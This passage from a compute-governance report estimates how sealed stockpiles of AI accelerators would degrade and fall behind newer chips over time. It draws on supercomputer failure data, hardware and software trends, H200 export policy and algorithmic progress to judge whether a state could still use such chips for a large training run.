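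*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM saw failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. These rates cover hardware in general, and a GPU server contains power supplies, network cards, drives and fans as well as accelerators. They are therefore a poor estimate of how often accelerators fail, but they are a reason for concern about the equipment around them.

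### Titan and Summit

The best support for the five-year claim comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. In *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report that for more than two years it had about one failure a week, when the laboratory had expected one a day. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015 and peaked when the machine was about three and a half years old, at an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, about half of the total.

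The fault was in the circuit boards, not the processors. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the manufacturer had fitted the boards with a resistor that was not sulfur-resistant. Silver sulfide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit, after which the card no longer worked and had to be replaced.

The 9,500 replacements also overstate the number of failures, because the laboratory replaced many cards before they failed. Nvidia used the cards' age, location and exposure to heat to predict which were at risk. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 cards installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had one of the two faults that signalled a failing board, many of them after around three and a half years. Few of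 the cards installed later failed, although they had less time to do so.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covered more than 100,000 GPU-years and found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine carried heat away. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* (2026), an analysis of the same data, finds that GPUs in the top cage survived less often than those in the bottom one. Goedecke reads the 2020 study's survival chart as showing that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage were still working after three years. After six years, the survival rate in that cage was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst.

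Summit, Titan's successor, had no comparable problem during the period covered by published data. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding et al., 2024) examined its 27,756 Nvidia V100s from January 2020 to May 2022 for double-bit errors, which are memory errors that the chip can detect but not correct. Only 112 GPUs (0.4%) had any. The monthly number did not rise as the machine aged, although GPUs with heavier long-term use were more likely to have errors later. Operators retired 11 of the 33 GPUs that had repeated errors. The study covers only memory, so the total number of dead GPUs may have been higher.

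The claim that most GPUs break within five years therefore does not hold for any of these machines. A bad batch can lose a large share of its cards in that time, especially if it runs hot, but well-made and well-cooled accelerators usually last longer.

### Wear that stops when the power is off

A sealed chip should do better still, because much of the damage in a working chip needs current, voltage or heat. One example is electromigration, in which the flow of electrons gradually pushes metal atoms along the chip's tiny wires until a gap opens or two wires touch. Engineers estimate how long it takes with Black's equation:

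median time to failure = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(Eₐ/kT)

J is the current density in the wire, T is the wire's absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A, n and Eₐ depend on the metal and the design, with n usually between 1 and 2. Wires fail sooner when they are hotter or carry more current. In a chip without power, J is zero, so the predicted time to failure is infinite.

Transistors age because the voltage across them slowly traps electric charge in their insulating layers, which makes them switch more slowly. The voltage can also eventually break through the insulation. Storage stops this kind of ageing and may reverse a little of it, because some of the trapped charge leaks away once the voltage is gone.

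Temperature changes also damage accelerators. Silicon, copper, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so the joints between them flex whenever a heavy job starts or ends. After enough cycles, a solder joint can crack or a connector can work loose. Cui and colleagues mention this as one reason a GPU may lose its internal connection to the server. The joints barely move in a warehouse with a steady temperature, but in an unheated building they would go through a mild cycle every day and a larger one every year.

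### Wear that continues in storage

Moisture is the main threat to a stored chip. Water vapor gets into plastic packages and settles on circuit boards, where it helps salts and other residues corrode the metal. Engineers often estimate the effect of humidity with Peck's relation, in which time to failure is roughly proportional to the inverse cube of relative humidity. Cutting the humidity from 60% to 20% would then make the parts last about 27 times as long. The relation comes from accelerated tests on parts under voltage, so the exact factor may not apply to sealed chips, but keeping the air dry is clearly worth the expense.

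Sulfur in the air can corrode silver and copper. Wang and colleagues say that current in the resistor was enough to cause the damage on Titan, even if the GPU was not working. It is unclear whether the same cards would have failed without power. Sulfur can tarnish silver without a current, however, so an owner who stored similar boards in polluted air would have reason to worry. Pure tin coatings can also grow thin metal whiskers, which may cause a short circuit when someone turns the power back on.

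Other parts of a server age faster than the accelerator. Electrolytic capacitors, common in power supplies, can dry out or lose part of their insulating layer, and suddenly returning them to full voltage may then destroy them. Raising the voltage slowly often restores the layer. The coin battery that keeps the server's clock running goes flat after some years. In liquid-cooled systems, seals harden and old coolant can corrode the metal or grow bacteria, so a careful owner would drain the pipes before storage. These parts are much cheaper and easier to buy than an H100, but a cluster cannot run without them, and replacing them could add weeks to reassembly if the owner has not prepared.

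Stored data can fade as well. Flash memory holds each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away over the years, and faster in warm conditions. The flash chips that hold an accelerator's firmware, the built-in software it needs to start, typically keep their contents for ten years or more. Solid-state drives can lose data sooner. The standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, requires a heavily used data-center drive to keep its data for only three months without power at 40°C. An owner who left the only copy of the drivers and training code on such drives might lose the software needed to use chips that still work. Separate backups on tape would prevent this, and an owner with the right tools could also rewrite faded firmware.

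### What the storage standards ask for

Manufacturers of aircraft, weapons and industrial machines often need a chip long after its maker has stopped producing it, so they buy a lifetime's supply and store it. The international standard IEC 62435 covers long-term storage, which it defines as more than about a year. It describes how semiconductors deteriorate, what records owners should keep, and how to package and store the parts. JEDEC publishes similar guidance. Owners keep the parts dry, at a steady and moderate temperature, and safe from static electricity, often in sealed bags with a drying agent or in cabinets filled with nitrogen. A standard moisture-proof bag has a shelf life of at least a year, after which the owner can check it and repack the parts.

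The standards set storage conditions but do not predict what share of chips will survive. Many of their precautions protect loose components before soldering, because tarnished contacts may not take solder and trapped moisture can crack a package in the soldering oven. An accelerator mounted on its board has already been soldered, but a complete board has many more parts that can corrode.

Missiles are a closer comparison, because they may sit in storage for ten years or more and then have to work immediately. US military engineers estimate the failure rate of dormant electronics by multiplying the rate in use by a conversion factor. The factor is roughly a tenth for integrated circuits on the ground, and higher for switches and some other parts. These factors come from older and far simpler components than an H100, which has stacked memory and billions of transistors, but they support the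 expectation that a chip in storage fails much less often than one in use.

### How many of 100,000 chips would survive?

If the same share of the remaining chips fails every year, the survival rate follows from a short formula:

survival rate after t years = (1 − annual failure rate)ᵗ

For 100,000 sealed chips and no repairs, it gives these results:

| Annual failure rate | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
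|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% (Delta's A100s) | 98,200 | 96,500 | 93,000 |
| 0.82% (Delta's H100s) | 96,000 | 92,100 | 84,800 |
| 3% (top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s) | 85,900 | 73,700 | 54,400 |
| 9% (from Llama 3's interruptions) | 62,400 | 38,900 | 15,200 |

All four rates come from running machines and only approximate losses in storage. They include damage that stops without power, such as electromigration, so they probably overstate the losses in a dry, cool warehouse. If the military factor of a tenth applied, even the 9% rate would fall to 0.9%, and about 96,000 chips would survive five years. But Delta's chips were in a clean, air-conditioned room where staff watched them every day, so its figures are a poor guide to losses in a damp warehouse or to faults that appear only when a chip first powers back on.

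The formula also assumes that chips fail independently at a steady rate, which was not true of Titan's cards. They failed rarely for more than two years, and then thousands failed in a short time because they shared a bad part. A stock of 100,000 identical accelerators could have a similar hidden defect, so neither an inspector nor a government counting on the stock could safely assume that almost no failures in the first three years meant almost none in the fourth.

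Nvidia began shipping H100s in 2022, so there cannot yet be direct evidence of how they hold up after five years in storage. The parties to an agreement could collect this evidence by testing a random sample of stored chips under supervision every year. If all 300 chips in a sample worked, the inspectors could be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the stock had failed. They would have to prevent the owner from tampering with the sample, because a government that wanted others to worry less about its stockpile would benefit if its chips appeared to be failing.

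Dead chips would also be scattered through the stock. H100 servers commonly hold eight accelerators. If 96% of the chips work, about 72% of these servers will have eight working chips. If only 62% of the chips work, about 2% of the servers will. The owner would have to test every chip and move good ones into complete sets, which takes skilled labor but no new accelerators. A government that needs only part of its stock can use the rest for spares. Titan's operators had a harder problem, since they wanted to keep the whole machine running and Nvidia no longer made the K20X.

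Chip failures alone would therefore have to be very severe to prevent a breakout. Under the earlier assumptions about training speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. At the 9% rate, the 62,400 chips left after five years would need 19 days, and the 15,200 left after twenty years would need 77 days.

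## How far do stored chips fall behind new ones?

Nvidia has followed the H100 with two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, and a Rubin chip does 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as an H100. For a breakout, the size of that gap matters less than whether an old chip can still complete the same training run, even if more slowly and at greater expense.

### How quickly new chips improve

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that speed per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. Some of that growth comes from shorter number formats, which chips handle faster. Rahman found that speed for 16-bit arithmetic alone grew 36% a year (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*).

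Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years from one chip generation to the next. Buyers have recently seen faster gains. Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar, averaged across spending on AI chips, has grown 49% a year since 2023. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

Energy efficiency has risen by 40% a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, has improved more slowly. It doubled about every four years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study of 47 chips. The study gives no trend for the links between chips.

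If these rates continued, a new chip would be ahead of a sealed one by the following factors:

| Measure | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 60% | 10 | 110 |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit only | 36% | 4.7 | 22 |
| Performance per dollar, by chip generation | 32% | 4 | 16 |
| Performance per dollar, chips bought since 2023 | 49% | 7.3 | 54 |
| Energy efficiency | 40% | 5.4 | 29 |
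| Memory bandwidth | 19% | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The rows measure overlapping kinds of progress, so multiplying them together would be wrong. The first row is also a little misleading, because chips have been getting bigger. A Blackwell-generation B200 contains two large pieces of silicon where an H100 has one, and each piece does only about 14% more 16-bit arithmetic than an H100.

### Four generations compared

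The newest generation on the market is Rubin. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips.

The comparison below uses Nvidia's specifications for the A100, H100 and Rubin, with the H100's speeds as Lockwood lists them. The B200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. All speeds are "dense", meaning they exclude a shortcut that skips half the multiplications. Nvidia often advertises speeds with the shortcut, which are twice as high.

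| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed | none | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed | none | none | 9,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 180 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Link speed within a server or rack (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
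| Power per chip, with its share of the server (kilowatts) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The H100's power figure is for a server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Rubin's figure comes from Nvidia's plan for 40,000 chips on a 100-megawatt site, so it includes cooling and other equipment. Rubin's memory and links are slightly slower than Nvidia first promised. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* gave the earlier figures of 22 terabytes per second for memory and 3.6 for links.

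Memory bandwidth rose almost sixfold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin, whereas it would have only doubled under the older trend.

The speed gap between old and new chips depends heavily on the number format. A Rubin is 13 times as fast as an A100 when both use 16-bit numbers, but 112 times as fast when the Rubin uses 4-bit numbers and the A100 its usual 16. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a very large model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell. At 16 bits, a Rubin is less than twice as fast as a B200, a Blackwell chip, so most of that gain must come from shorter formats. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits, so this source of progress is nearly used up. Chips sealed in 2026 may therefore fall behind more slowly than chips from 2016 did.

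### Which disadvantages could stop a run?

The most obvious disadvantage of old chips is that a developer needs more of them. Matching the 16-bit performance of 100,000 H100s takes about 317,000 A100s. Including servers, the A100s draw up to 258 megawatts, compared with 128 for the H100s. This usually just adds expense, but it becomes an obstacle if the developer has no site with that much power, because a new grid connection can take years.

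A larger cluster also breaks down more often. At the per-chip interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 317,000 A100s would stop about every ten minutes, and a run that had to restart from its last saved copy each time would make little progress. Engineers can now work around this by keeping the rest of a cluster running when one part fails, but it would still be a serious difficulty for a state working in secret and in a hurry.

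A stockpile of 100,000 A100s or H100s has far more memory in total than it needs to train a model with a trillion parameters. During training, the chips must hold the parameters and the data used to adjust them, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter with a common method, or 16 terabytes for a model of this size. That would fill the memory of 200 A100s or H100s, or 56 Rubins. But because the older chips have less memory each, engineers have to split the model into more pieces, and the chips spend more of their time exchanging data.

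Those exchanges take longer over slower links. The fastest links usually join only the eight chips of an H100 server, compared with 72 in a Rubin rack. Industry experts told Khan and colleagues that most training does not need such large groups, although clusters of well over 100,000 chips may lose some speed. The groups can also be enlarged, as Google did in 2020 when it connected two eight-chip A100 machines into a group of 16.

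Links matter more for inference, which is now also a substantial part of training because reinforcement learning has a model generate many answers and rewards the good ones. For a common type of large model, the experts thought inference on H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much as on Blackwell when users need quick answers. The gap almost disappears when answers can come slowly. A developer generating answers for training can usually wait, so the extra cost should be nearer the low end.

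The lack of 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic slows training but does not prevent it. An A100 can do the same work with 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can store numbers in 4 bits and calculate with 8. In 2025, developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats. The fast circuits in the V100, Nvidia's main training chip before the A100, handle only the older of two 16-bit formats, according to the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory (ALCF, 2021). That format covers a narrower range of values, and large training runs are more likely to go wrong with it. Even so, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s.

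### The end of software and cloud support

Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA. Version 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for three generations of chips after eight to eleven years: Maxwell (2014), Pascal (2016, including the P100) and Volta (2017, including the V100). If Nvidia supports later chips for as long, it will drop the A100 between 2028 and 2031 and the H100 between 2030 and 2033.

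When Nvidia stops supporting a chip, existing programs still run on it. An owner can keep using CUDA 12 on a V100 indefinitely, but Nvidia will not fix new bugs or adapt new libraries to the chip. Outside programmers may drop an old chip even sooner. FlashAttention-2, a popular program that speeds up one of the heaviest steps in training, came out in 2023 without support for the V100. A state with only V100s would have to use an older version or write its own.

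Updating code for stored chips takes scarce engineers and perhaps months of work, which would lengthen reassembly time if nobody had done it in advance. A few unsealed chips of the same model would let engineers keep the code up to date. Missing software would stop a run only if the owner had no copy of the old drivers and could not get one.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, retired its P100 machines in September 2023, seven years after the chip's launch, and its main V100 machines in September 2025, eight years after launch. This makes V100s harder to rent but doesn't affect what a government can do with V100s it already owns.

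### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on old and new chips

Suppose a state takes 100,000 chips out of storage for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. No large run reaches the chips' top speed, because they have to wait for data and for each other. Meta's Llama 3 run managed about 40%, a share that engineers call utilisation. The length of the run is then:

days = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second × 0.4 × 86,400)

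For the H100, with 16-bit numbers, this gives 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400), or about 29 days. The 12 days quoted earlier for the same run assumed 8-bit numbers and half the top speed. The other chips compare as follows, with power at its maximum:

| 100,000 chips | Days | Power (megawatts) | Electricity (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 231 | 44 | 243 |
| A100 | 93 | 81 | 181 |
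| H100 | 29 | 128 | 90 |
| B200 | 13 | 179 | 55 |
| Rubin | 7 | 250 | 43 |

Older chips draw less power but use more energy, because they run for much longer. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $18 million with A100s and $5.5 million with B200s. The difference would matter little to a government, since 100,000 new B200s would cost billions of dollars. The A100s would need less than half as much power as the B200s, which could make a secret site easier to supply and perhaps to hide, although other countries would have 93 days to find it instead of 13.

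If each chip used its shortest number format, the H100s would finish in about 15 days, the B200s in three and the Rubins in under one, while the A100s would still take 93 days. The figures for the newer chips are best cases because they assume that 4-bit training works at this scale and keeps the chips as busy as longer formats do.

Frontier training runs in 2026 used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers seldom publish such figures, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most Claude models released that year had used less compute than that. Other companies' largest runs may have been bigger. But 100,000 H100s could complete even a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months.

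### The dispute over selling older chips to China

In 2025, US officials had to decide how useful an older chip is to a rival that cannot buy the newest ones. Nvidia had designed the H20, a much slower relative of the H100, to comply with US export limits. The US government restricted H20 sales in April and allowed them again in August. In September, China told its companies not to buy Nvidia's products. In December, President Trump agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200. The Commerce Department issued rules for these sales on January 13, 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

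Supporters of selling the H200 to China pointed to the chip's age. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the sale would not squander the United States' main advantage, because Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell. Khan and colleagues replied, in effect, that leading AI companies had not finished moving to Blackwell. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including the top seven, still relied mainly on Hopper, the H200's generation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a similar account of the largest clusters. The H200 was outclassed, but developers were still training frontier models on Hopper chips.

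Khan and colleagues estimate that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally fast one built from B300s, the best Blackwell chips, when both use 8-bit numbers. Their inputs make it possible to rebuild the sum. For the same total speed, H200 servers cost 1.23 times as much as B300 servers, going by rental rates. The cluster needs 2.25 times as many of them, so networking costs 2.25 times as much, and it uses 1.52 times the energy. Servers account for 71% of a B300 cluster's cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%:

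relative cost = 0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45

The same calculation with their figures for older chips, which have to use 16-bit numbers, gives about three times the cost for A100s and ten times for V100s. Networking makes up more than two-thirds of the V100 cost, because it takes 36 V100 servers to match one B300 server. If developers learn to train entirely with 4-bit numbers, H200s will fall further behind too, and a dollar spent on an H200 cluster will buy only about 20% as much computing as a dollar spent on B300s.

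These penalties apply to a buyer choosing what to order. A state that already owns sealed H200s has paid for the servers, the largest expense, and for the network equipment if it kept it. Its extra cost is mostly electricity. If a separation regime removed the switches and cables, the extra cost would also include networking, which would add the most for the oldest chips.

Old chips can also make up for their lack of speed if they are cheap or plentiful. Khan and colleagues calculate that, without US exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how far American companies adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

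Some commentators went further and treated slow chips as incapable of large training runs. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a July 2025 interview in *People's Daily*, according to which the Nvidia chip then available to China was inadequate for training models with a trillion parameters. The observatory calls this chip the H200, but at that date it must have been the H20. An H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need around 195 days for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company racing its competitors might well call that unusable, but a government with nothing better could still finish the run.

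### Outclassed or unable

Companies generally stop training frontier models on a chip while it can still do the work. Epoch AI studied five chip designs, starting with the V100, and measured the time from each one's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A model counted as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Khan and colleagues expect shorter periods in future because Nvidia is releasing new chips more often. These periods depend on when developers found better chips to buy, and a breakout state may not have that option.

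Whether a stock of old chips is still adequate depends on the task. In 2025, Nvidia ended CUDA support for the V100 and Azure retired it, yet 100,000 of them could in theory complete a 2026-sized frontier training run in under eight months. They would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues in 2.3 days. Newer chips do not reduce a working stock's ability to reach fixed targets like these.

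Stored chips can fall behind quickly because frontier training runs keep growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the training compute of the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 per year since 2010. If that growth continued from 10²⁶ FLOP, a frontier run on 100,000 H100s would take four months after one year and 16 months after two. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, partly because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and still finish first. A state limited to sealed chips gains no better hardware by waiting, so it might accept a longer run, but the frontier would have advanced further by the time the run finished.

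Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in frontier training compute. At about four times a year, that growth compounds to roughly a million times in a decade. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes a factor of 12 over ten years to more efficient hardware and a factor of 8 to shorter number formats, or about 100 together. The remaining factor of about 10,000 came mostly from clusters with more chips and more power, and from longer runs. A sealed stock therefore falls behind the frontier mainly because its owner cannot add to it, and much less because its chips are old.

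## Do better algorithms make old chips more capable?

A sealed H100 will do the same arithmetic in its tenth year as in its first, but training an equally capable model may take much less arithmetic by then. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, such as better network designs and better selection of data. *Algorithmic progress* is the resulting fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train last year and developers can match it with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year, the algorithmic gain is a factor of 3.

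*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a reference date. With a gain of 3, 10,000 H100s can produce what 30,000 would have produced with the older methods. Because new methods are information, a state can learn them while its chips are in storage. The stock can therefore become more dangerous even if the state cannot add chips to it.

### Measuring the gain

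To measure the gain, researchers need to compare models released years apart. Most tests are useless for this, because they are too hard for the old models or too easy for the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem by putting models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

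score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step was to separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing power:

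C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. They then worked out b for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. When b rises, developers can reach the same C with a smaller F:

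annual gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The first Llama generation implies a gain of a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. The plausible range across all three is 1 (no progress) to 50. When they followed the models with the best algorithms of their day instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

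Small differences in the annual rate of algorithmic progress become large over the life of an agreement. After five years, a fourfold annual gain multiplies effective compute by about 1,000, and a sixfold annual gain multiplies it by about 7,800.

Better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 capability units a year to what a fixed amount of compute can produce. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so slightly more than half of its progress came from algorithms. At 0.3 units a year, a sealed stock of chips would gain 1.5 units in five years, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

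Some of that gain requires extra compute that training figures leave out. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such a model can be better than its predecessor for the same training compute, but it needs more compute each time someone uses it. A state with a fixed stock of chips would need capacity for this as well as for training.

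### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in late 2026

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses.

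Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some of the models took considerably less compute to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026; roughly "Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOP"). He warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some powerful models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently.

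These statements show that a frontier model can take less compute than outsiders thought, but they do not give a rate of progress, which would require knowing the compute and capability of each model. A ceiling on the training run's compute also excludes the experiments that produced the recipe, which a state that obtained the recipe would not have to repeat.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. He guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 H100s could finish the run in 29 days instead of 87.

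OpenAI's disclosure concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analyses these figures for the evaluation group METR, finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, and that measures of overall capability did not speed up as much.

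This does not establish a sevenfold rise in algorithmic progress, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI may have improved its algorithms and increased its compute at the same time. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described its model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the steep part of the curve reflects delayed gains arriving together, and a sealed stock of chips would benefit only from the gains that came from research.

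The data fit that explanation fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also relays doubts about the measurement, including that the sample was small and that changes in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have affected the result.

Loss can also miss progress completely, because it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The method of Ho and colleagues is better for estimating how quickly a fixed stock of chips becomes more useful, despite its wide range, because it starts from what finished models can do.

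### The effective compute of a sealed stock

The gain and the failure rate of the chips can go into one formula:

effective compute after t years = number of chips × (annual survival rate)ᵗ × (annual algorithmic gain)ᵗ

The result is in chips of the original kind using the original methods. For 100,000 sealed H100s after five years, it gives:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Total gain | Effective H100s if 0.82% fail each year | Effective H100s if 9% fail each year | FLOP to match a model that first took 10²⁶ |
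|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 96,000 | 62,400 | 10²⁶ |
| 1.5 | 8 | 729,000 | 474,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 240 | 23 million | 15 million | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 7,800 | 746 million | 485 million | 1.3 × 10²² |

Hardware failure makes little difference unless algorithms stop improving. Even if 9% of chips failed each year, which is probably far too high for stored chips, any algorithmic gain above a factor of 1.1 a year would outweigh the losses. A threefold annual gain would make up for five years of such failures in about five months. By comparison, raising the annual gain from 1.5 to 3 multiplies the chips' capability after five years by 32.

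The last column also matters for the limits in an agreement. Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that a cap on training compute does not pause AI, because better algorithms and data still allow better models below the cap. With a threefold gain each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start would fit under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues after 4.2 years. With a 1.5-fold gain each year, it would take more than 11 years.

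All of these figures are for a fixed target. If rivals know the same methods, they get the same gain on their own chips, and the owner of the sealed stock is no closer to catching up.

The bottom row is also hard to believe as a forecast. It would make 100,000 old chips equivalent to hundreds of millions of chips, whereas Epoch AI counted about 20 million frontier chips worldwide. Past gains came from an industry that was rapidly buying more chips, and an agreement to seal chips would change that.

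### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but they did not have enough data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that much of the gain depends on scale.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines an earlier estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times each year. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute training then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Including other published improvements kept the total below a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5 times each year.

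Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, from modest in a small training run to enormous in a large one, so the measured gain depends on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues also found that several improvements used together can save less compute than multiplying their separate savings would suggest.

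A critical comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the researchers removed only six techniques and left out many that recent Chinese models use, including DeepSeek-V3's fine-grained "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of the network for each piece of text. Most of the omitted techniques became important after 2023, so leaving them out does little to weaken an account of 2012 to 2023. The objection is stronger against using the small-scale rate of 1.5 as a forecast.

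The NanoGPT speedrun also shows fast progress at small scale. In this open competition, programmers try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, according to the summary page *evidence on ai r d progress from nanogpt*. This is a 31-fold gain in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year, on unchanged chips. But the competitors started with a recipe that nobody had tuned for speed, and they had only one small target to optimise for. Some of their tricks would not help in a frontier run.

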